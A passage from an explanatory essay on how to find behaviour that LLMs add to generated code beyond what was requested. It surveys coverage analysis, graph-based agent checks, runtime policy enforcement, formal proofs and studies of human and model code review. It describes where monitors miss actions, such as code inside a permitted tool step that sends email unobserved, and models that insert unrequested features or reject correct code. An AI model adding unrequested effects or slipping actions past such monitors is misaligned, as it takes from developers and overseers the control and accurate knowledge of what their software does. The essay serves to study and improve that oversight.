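| Extraneous or dead code | The code traces to no requirement and the program does not need it | Remove it, or make sure that it cannot run by accident |
| Deactivated code | The code is for another configuration of the program | Record this and make sure that it cannot run by accident |

Suppose a model adds a fallback to the save function that writes to a local file when the database is offline. If no requirement mentions an offline database, no requirements-based test will trigger the fallback, and the coverage report will list its lines as unexecuted. The developers must then either write the missing requirement or remove the code.

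Some additions appear only under a stricter measure of coverage. Suppose the specification requires `save` to write the record if the database is online and to queue it otherwise, and the model writes this rule:

if authorised and online, write the record; otherwise, queue it

The requirements don't mention authorisation, so the tester uses an authorised caller throughout, once with the database online and once with it offline. Every statement runs, and the decision is true once and false once, so statement and decision coverage are both 100%. But modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. No test has an unauthorised caller with the database online, and the developers find the added permission check because of this gap. NASA suggests 100% coverage on all three measures for its most critical class of software.

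Coverage analysis does not reveal added code that runs in ordinary use. If the line that sends an email comes straight after the line that writes the record, every successful test executes both, and coverage is complete on any measure. NASA warns that executing code does not test it in every situation, but here even testing every situation would not help unless somebody compared the email with the requirements. The same is true of DiscoverUVs. Mission control sends it before making any plan, so a single ordinary mission executes the code for the request and the reply. Chilenski and Kurtz's statement that coverage analysis generally identifies unspecified function is therefore too optimistic for additions like these.

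If developers removed the email line and reran the tests, as Goel and colleagues did with units of agents' patches, they would find that the tests still pass. This method would work less well for DiscoverUVs, because mission control waits for the reply and the tests would fail without it. Traceability suits this case better. If developers must link each piece of code to a requirement, they have to name the one behind DiscoverUVs. They could cite the step that turns the brief into a plan, but they would have to defend that choice.

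Compilers also add code. A C++ compiler, for example, inserts instructions that dispose of an object's parts, although the programmer wrote no code to do this. Chilenski and Kurtz distinguish 32 cases according to whether a function appears in the high-level requirements, the design, the source code, the compiled code and the final executable. DiscoverUVs appears in the program but in neither the requirements nor the design. A function that the compiler inserts appears only in the compiled code and the executable, so measuring coverage of the source can miss it. For some features of object-oriented languages, Chilenski and Kurtz therefore recommend measuring coverage of the compiled code too, or tracing that code back to the source.

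Finding unexecuted code before release does not protect an aircraft from errors that occur in flight. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends identifying foreseeable sources of unintended behaviour during design, such as numbers that grow too large or tasks that compete for the same resource. For levels A and B, it also recommends considering protection that operates while the software runs, because static analysis (examining a program without running it) may not be adequate alone.

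### Checking LLM agents before and during a run

Developers of LLM agents now have tools for both approaches. Many agent frameworks store a program's steps as a graph, which a tool can examine before the program runs. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts this graph from programs in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. The tool makes six structural checks:

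- The program can reach every exit from the start.
- Every step that the program can reach leads to some exit.
- No step except an exit is a dead end.
- Every move out of a routing step depends on a condition.
- The graph contains at least one human step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves to include typical mistakes. It found structural defects in five. One of these, a program for sorting email, drafted replies to ordinary messages but never sent them, because the drafting step was not connected to the sending step. Because the researchers planted the defects, the result shows that the tool can find them, but not how common they are in practice.

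The tool also reported that ten workflows had no human step, though some low-risk workflows may not need one. The researchers give a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false alarm, which implies only three clear violations and six arguable cases. In LangGraph programs, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss an approval step called "manager sign-off".

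None of the six checks tests whether a step belongs in the program. If a model inserted a step that requests a list of vehicles and connected it properly at both ends, the graph would pass all six. But a developer can add policies, such as one that forbids a named email tool, and these apply to every path through the graph, including paths that no test has taken. In the evaluation, Xavier and colleagues compared this method with 180 randomly generated traces. For two common types of policy, checking the graph found every violation that appeared in the traces, and one more, where a workflow drafted an email without a human review. However, if code inside another step sends the email directly, the policy can't detect it, because the graph shows only the step.

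*MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), from Cisco, checks agents' actions during the run. A developer's specification lists the agents, the tools each may use and the agents to which each may delegate work. When an agent tries to call a tool, the runtime checks the call against the specification and any extra policies, records the decision, and makes the call only if the rules permit it. It rejects tools and delegations that the specification does not list, which is close to applying a closed reading at the moment of action.

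The researchers tested the extra policies on a travel planner in which a moderator agent delegates to three specialists, all running on GPT-4o. They added four controls: a recorder, a spending limit, a filter for forbidden values and a switch that halts the program after repeated tool failures. On six ordinary queries, the controls never intervened, and the traces were identical to those from runs without the controls. When the researchers set the destination in another query to a forbidden city, the filter blocked the route-planning agent's database call before it ran, and the other three agents behaved as before. Each check took about 1.4 milliseconds, and all the checks together took 0.12% of the query time.

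These results show that the controls add little overhead and can stop a call in time. They are weaker evidence about added behaviour, because the researchers tested a forbidden value in an expected call and report no test with an undeclared tool. The traces were identical partly because a cache supplied the same model answers in both conditions. Even without the cache, six queries would be too few to show that the controls never block legitimate work.

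The travel planner's specification lists whom the moderator may contact but not what it may ask. An equivalent specification for the fleet would permit contact between mission control and the manager, so DiscoverUVs would pass. A stricter one could list the permitted kinds of message and block DiscoverUVs, but mission control waits for UVList before planning, so the mission would stop unless mission control had code to handle a refusal. During development, it is usually more useful to record an unspecified message and let the run continue, and to block only actions that could do harm. The runtime also largely doesn't monitor what a tool's own code does. If a timetable lookup also sent an email, the runtime would record only one permitted tool call.

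### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof covers every run of a program, including those that no tester thought of. If φ is the property and T the set of traces the program can produce, the proof establishes that

φ(t) is true for every t in T

Agentproof, for example, turns each policy into a monitor with a few states. The monitor for a forbidden tool has two, "safe" and "violated". Agentproof then pairs each step in the graph with each state of the monitor and searches every reachable pair. A graph with 12 steps gives at most 24 pairs for this monitor. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search never reaches "violated", no path through the graph uses the forbidden tool. The search may raise false alarms, because it includes paths that the real program would never take.

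The guarantee covers only what the property mentions. Suppose φ concerns only the database. The traces ⟨call, write, confirm⟩ and ⟨call, write, email, confirm⟩ contain the same database event, write, so φ is either true of both or false of both. A proof of φ can't distinguish them, however carefully someone checks it. To exclude the email, the developer has to include outgoing mail in the model and prove that `save` leaves it unchanged, or prove that every trace of the program is in P.

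A proof also depends on the assumptions that connect the model to the real program. *The Specification Spectrum* describes a "boundary problem", in which a proved core exchanges data with databases, caches and other unproved components. Agentproof's results depend on extracting the graph correctly, which the researchers checked on 27 small test cases, and on the program not changing its graph while running. In aviation, the FAA does not allow developers to use DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, as a stand-alone document, so a team that relies on proofs must still apply DO-178C.

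Finally, the property itself may be wrong. One of Agentproof's sample policies, labelled "Deploy approval", has the form

deploy → F approve

where F means "at some later point". It requires an approval after a deployment, although the purpose of an approval is normally to come first. As Xavier and colleagues define the rule, a violation occurs only if a second deployment takes place before any approval. A program that deploys once and never asks anyone therefore satisfies it, and a correct proof would confirm this. The tool's optional check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step comes much closer to what the label promises.

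## What human review can and cannot catch

A trace checker can report that mission control sent DiscoverUVs, and a formal proof can show that it never sends the message in any run. Neither can determine whether the fleet's operators would want it sent, and the usual argument for human review starts from this limit.

### The argument for human review

The argument has four premises:

1. A specification leaves some behaviour open, and the model that writes the code settles part of it.
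2. Tests can reveal an addition, but they can't determine whether anyone wants it.
3. Judging an addition takes knowledge of what the program is for.
4. Somebody has to answer for the result.

The conclusion is that someone who knows the program's purpose and is responsible for it should review the behaviour the model added before anyone relies on the program. Even if this is right, the reviewer may miss the additions.

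Specifications leave behaviour open in practice, and listing everything the code may do only moves the judgement earlier. An author who lists what `save` may do has to decide whether to allow a permission check before seeing one. If they forget to consider it, they will have to decide when the check turns up in the code.

Tests can also apply a judgement that somebody made earlier. If the specification forbids sending email, a test can check that the code sends none. A person has to make a new judgement only about additions that nobody anticipated. Ordinary tests are worst at revealing those, so a reviewer can't rely on test failures to find them.

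It is less clear that the judgement has to come from a person. A reviewer mostly needs information, and people can lack it too. An outside programmer who has read only the one-sentence specification of `save` knows no more than a model does about whether customers expect an email. A model that could read the team's messages and past decisions might know more than that programmer.

Models can also recognise some of their own additions. In the self-audits that Goel and colleagues ran, models dropped some additions but kept most. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announces a coding benchmark from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, also describes models as struggling to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. For now, these limits are a good reason to ask for review from someone who knows the program's purpose, rather than from any programmer who happens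 to be free.

Even if models judged additions better than people do, responsibility would still be a reason to involve people, because a model can't pay damages or lose a professional licence. But people can answer for code they have not read, as the head of a large software team usually does. Responsibility therefore requires someone with the authority to decide how much checking is enough and to stop a release. Whether anyone should read the code depends on how much the reading helps.

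### What maintainers accept

Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge, send back or reject. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects with 567 that the same people had written for the same projects without an agent.

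| | With Claude Code | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| More than one purpose, in a sample of merged pull requests | 39.9% | 12.2% |

Most of the rejections were for reasons related to the project, such as another solution already existing or the pull request being too large. When developers revised an agent's pull request before merging it, 47.7% of the revisions involved fixing bugs and 23.4% involved code style.

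Changes with several purposes may include work that nobody requested, but Watanabe and colleagues can't tell how often, because they did not compare the changes with the developers' original requests. The most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a bug fix or a restructuring, and many maintainers want tests.

These pull requests date from early 2025, and a developer had already judged each one worth submitting. Maintainers are harsher on work that nobody has selected or corrected. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

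As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. The researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified's tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. But with only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

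The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor quality. An unrequested feature could fall under any of these, so the study does not show how often additions caused rejections. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after maintainers comment on it. That difference probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 83.8% that Watanabe and colleagues found.

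FrontierCode tests newer models against similar standards. It aims to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Patches are graded with hidden tests and with criteria written by maintainers, which include correct behaviour, style and the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. At its launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison.

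A patch that fails any of the essential criteria gets zero, and the others get a weighted share of the points, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches. Cognition also put more emphasis on thoroughness in the new version. This could reward a model for handling a case that the request left out, even though the user sometimes doesn't want that addition and a reviewer should remove it.

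### What reviewers miss

In METR's baseline, reviewers rejected about 15 of the 47 human-written patches that an earlier review had approved. The experiment's design may explain some of these rejections, since the reviewers had no automated checks and were looking at old problems. They rated most of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. Still, one maintainer's approval of an added feature is weak evidence that another would approve it.

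A merge doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code closely. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) covers 387 pull requests in which agents changed build files, the instructions for assembling a program from its source code. Developers merged 61.4% of them, in most cases as soon as the automated checks had passed and without changing anything. The changes may have been good enough to need no editing, or the developers may have relied on the checks. Pull requests can also go unmerged for reasons other than faults in the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged* (2026), which covers 8,106 attempted fixes, links many of the unmerged fixes to incomplete work or failing tests, but others to timing and the project's workflow.

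Careful review takes time. *CHIA* (2026) describes agents that fixed bugs in CIRCT, an open-source compiler for hardware designs. A graduate student new to the compiler needed about an hour per bug to check the agents' changes, and ten more minutes to prepare each pull request. At that rate, one person could handle about 34 fixes in a 40-hour week, while the number of agents producing fixes could keep growing. The LLVM project, which includes CIRCT, objects to contributions that no human has reviewed, because they leave the reviewing to the maintainers.

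Maintainers have begun to limit pull requests, and *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub now lets them cap the number open per user or turn pull requests off altogether. The study also found that many of the reasons maintainers gave for calling a contribution "slop" were subjective and hard to check automatically. Some called a change pointless, which is the kind of judgement that advocates of human review want people to make. Others thought a change looked like AI output, which has little to do with what the program does.

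These studies count merges, reasons and hours, but not the additions that reviewers miss. To measure those, researchers would have to plant known additions in otherwise correct programs and count how many the reviewers found under both light and heavy workloads. Long patches probably make additions easier to miss, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Some additions, such as an email sent on every hundredth call, should be easier to see in the code than in a test. Other behaviour, such as a framework's retries or a library's network connections, does not appear in the generated code, so a reviewer who reads only the generated files can miss it.

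### Automated reviewers

A second model can read patches much faster than a person, but it may object to correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models task descriptions with correct solutions and asked whether the code met the requirements. The table shows how often the models correctly answered yes on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

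| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 52.4% | 59.1% | 78.0% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 22.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 11.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| A comparison of required and actual behaviour | 85.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict and offer a fix, it rejected 89% of the correct programs. Jin and Chen attribute this to a tendency to assume that code needs correcting. The pattern was weaker in other tests, and on another set of tasks Claude did better when it had to explain itself. The three models tested are now old, so the exact rates no longer matter much. But the tendency is still relevant to additions, because a model that finds faults in correct code and repairs them will add unnecessary code.

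The comparison prompt asked the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code actually does, and compare the two. This is a sensible way to look for additions, since the description could include an email that the requirements do not mention. Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that asked the model to list the requirements and check the code against each one. A program that meets every requirement but also sends an unrequested email would pass that check. The experiment did not test either prompt on added behaviour. It also scored the models only on correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

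*Adversarial Review* replaces a single reviewer with a reviewer and a critic, which must agree before the coding agent edits anything. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of solved tasks from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the critic corrected the reviewer, and the coding agent then fixed the underlying cause in about 20 lines. The other two methods produced patches of 45 and 50 lines for the same task that treated only the symptom, and both failed.

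Under the same arrangement in the Astropy task described earlier, the reviewer's question about the read function led the coding agent to add a method that nobody had requested, and the patch then failed the hidden tests. A human reviewer could have asked the same question, but the developer who made the request could have answered that this case did not matter.

Agreement between the two models is also unreliable. When the researchers used the method to review existing pull requests, a critic reported a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing code, and the critic then agreed. *Adversarial Review* calls this "false consensus". Requiring the models to cite code for their objections raised the method's score from 0.457 to 0.533, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human reviewers' comments. A single reviewer scored 0.495. The researchers suggest adding a critic that checks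 scope, which would address the Astropy problem more directly.

Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, build verification into the creation of the agents themselves. Their system turns a task description into a set of agents, each with a contract that states its inputs, outputs and rules. It then repeats a loop:

1. Generate an agent or an output.
2. Verify it against the contract, partly by having a model simulate how the agent would behave.
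3. Attribute any failure to the agent itself, to an agent that supplied its input, or to the way the system divided the task.
4. Refine the part responsible and try again.

Removing verification from the agent-building stage lowered the system's score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 82.7 to 75.6. Removing any other single part lowered the score less, but Xu and Tai ran each version only once and did not repeat the comparison on coding tasks.

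A model also writes the contract that the loop enforces. In Xu and Tai's coding example, one agent infers unusual cases from the description and another plans how to handle them. The contract then requires the code to check for every planned case, so if the planner adds a case that the user never wanted, the verifier will reject any program that leaves it out. A person could prevent this by reading the contract, which is much shorter than the code.

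### The case against reading generated code

In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) argues that people could maintain specifications and tests without reading the generated code. A specification would contain requirements, contracts, interfaces, tests and goals such as speed. When a requirement changes, a person edits the specification and an agent regenerates the program. Poor structure and missing comments no longer matter if only machines read the code.

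There is a precedent for not reading generated code. Users of GeneXus, a commercial development platform, maintained data definitions and business rules but did not read the programs the platform generated in languages such as Java and COBOL. Reading would be even less practical with a language model, because a regenerated program may have a completely different structure from the last one. A reviewer who had read the old version could not then just check the differences.

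Di Santi tested the idea on two small programs, one that calculates the price of an order and one that decides whether to grant access. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote each program ten times from a fixed specification, in a low-level language that few people would want to read. All 20 versions passed their tests, which consisted of 1,013 cases for each pricing program and 1,020 for each access program.

Di Santi acknowledges that ten successes are weak evidence of how often a version would fail. If one version in four failed, ten in a row would still pass about 6% of the time. The tests also compared only the programs' printed answers and, for the access program, the exit status it returned to the operating system. A pricing program that gave the right total but also sent the order to an outside server could have passed all 1,013 cases.

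GeneXus is also an imperfect precedent because it applies fixed rules and produces the same output from the same input. Di Santi recognises that a language model can violate a specification without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the code. One of the experiment's prompts tells the agent not to add features and to state its assumption in a comment where the specification is ambiguous, but people who never open the file will not see that comment.

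The proposal also moves work into the specification. The pricing specification needs six requirements, seven contracts and two tables to define one function. Di Santi calls this burden "specification debt", which grows when the requirements go out of date or the tests are too weak. He also argues that a model should not grade its own work. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when a model writes tests for its own code, the user has to check the tests as well.

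Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved, but they agree with Di Santi on much. They expect people to spend more effort on specifying and evaluating software even if models write nearly all of the code, because many decisions depend on personal taste or on facts that only one organisation knows. They answer the objection that human evaluation costs too much by saying that researchers can use simulated users and automatic measures of readability. This reply concerns research on coding agents and does not reduce the hour a maintainer spends on each fix.

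The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Di Santi accepts that some fields will still need human review. The open question is how people would learn about behaviour that neither the specification nor the tests mention. They could read every line of code, or examine a record or a plain description of what the program does.

### Making validation easier

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the text follows the program closely. A model then tries to link each part of the text to the sentence in the user's request that it implements. When a part has no link, the tool can ask the user whether the extra behaviour is intended.

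For `save`, the description might contain the line "send an email to the record's owner". No sentence in the specification mentions an email, so the line has no link and the tool shows the user a question about it, which people who can't program can answer. However, a model first checks whether an unlinked step is redundant or a reasonable improvement. A step like DiscoverUVs might look reasonable enough that the user never sees a question about it.

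Yuan and colleagues designed the tool after studying about 400 bugs in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They judged that a reader could recognise more than 80% of the bugs from a description in English. Of those, between 43.6% and 46.7% arose because the request left something out. For instance, some programs filtered out records that the user wanted to keep, or returned a fallback value when the user expected an error. The bugs that a reader might not recognise mostly involved details of Python and its libraries, including side effects of library calls, which the description may not reveal.

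Across two benchmarks and two models, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from a range of 28.7–73.2% to a range of 65.4–93.5%. Most of these results come from users simulated by a language model that had access to the correct program, and therefore always to the intended behaviour. A real user may never have thought about what should happen when, for example, the database is offline.

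Eight people also tried the tool and three alternatives on eight tasks. They rated it highest for finding problems and for how confident they felt in the code, though developers' confidence doesn't reliably show whether their programs work. With GPT-5.4, the tool generated an average of 8.8 questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. About 45% of the finance questions led to no change in the code. With so many questions to answer, users may give the later ones little thought.

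### A review procedure

The following procedure, an untested illustration, combines human judgement with the checks described earlier. The reviewer spends most of their time examining how the program affects anything outside itself.

1. **List the visible effects.** Run the program with tools that record its messages, file changes, database changes and network connections. Then search the code and its libraries for actions that did not occur in those runs, such as an email on every hundredth call. A model can draft the list, but the recordings should come from the program itself.
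2. **Trace each effect to a requirement.** Write down the sentence, diagram or rule that calls for it. If the link depends on a generous reading, treat the effect as an addition.
3. **Decide what to do with each addition.** Accept it and add it to the specification, remove it, or ask the person who knows the purpose. An effect that breaks a stated requirement is a fault and needs fixing, even if it looks helpful.
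4. **Run the checks again** after every change, in each framework where the program will run.

For a generated version of `save`, the result might look like this:

| Visible effect | Requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the record | "writes the record to the database" | Keep |
| Refuses callers without permission | None | Ask who may write, then accept and document |
| Emails the record to its owner | None | Ask, and remove it if nobody wants it |
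| Confirms a save when the database is offline | Contradicts the meaning of the confirmation | Fix |

A question to the owner should describe one concrete effect. "Should `save` email the owner after every write?" is easier to answer than "Is this code all right?" If the owner accepts an addition, the specification needs a rule for it and the test suite needs a test. Otherwise the next model to generate the program may leave the addition out.

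Removing behaviour that the model added can break the program. A reviewer who removes the DiscoverUVs exchange also has to replace the planning step that depends on it. Accepting the exchange takes work too, because someone has to write the missing rules for the list and for a lost reply.

Suppose the owner accepts the added behaviour with a five-second timeout. If all the agents share one PADE process, a vehicle agent that sleeps can delay the reply past the timeout, and an approval based on a JADE run would not cover this. For LLM agents, the reviewer should also check for actions repeated after a retry and for questions the framework inserted, and should run each version several times because the model's answers vary.

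How much review is needed depends on how much harm an addition could cause and whether it could be undone. A script that renames copies of holiday photographs needs little more than a look at the results. For a program that handles medical records, someone should also read the code that sends data, and a second person should approve any new destination. In the Honda simulation, a lost UVList would only have stalled the run. With real vehicles in the air and on the water, reviewers should test lost replies and failing vehicles before the first mission, and the operator should be able to bring the fleet back without relying on mission control.
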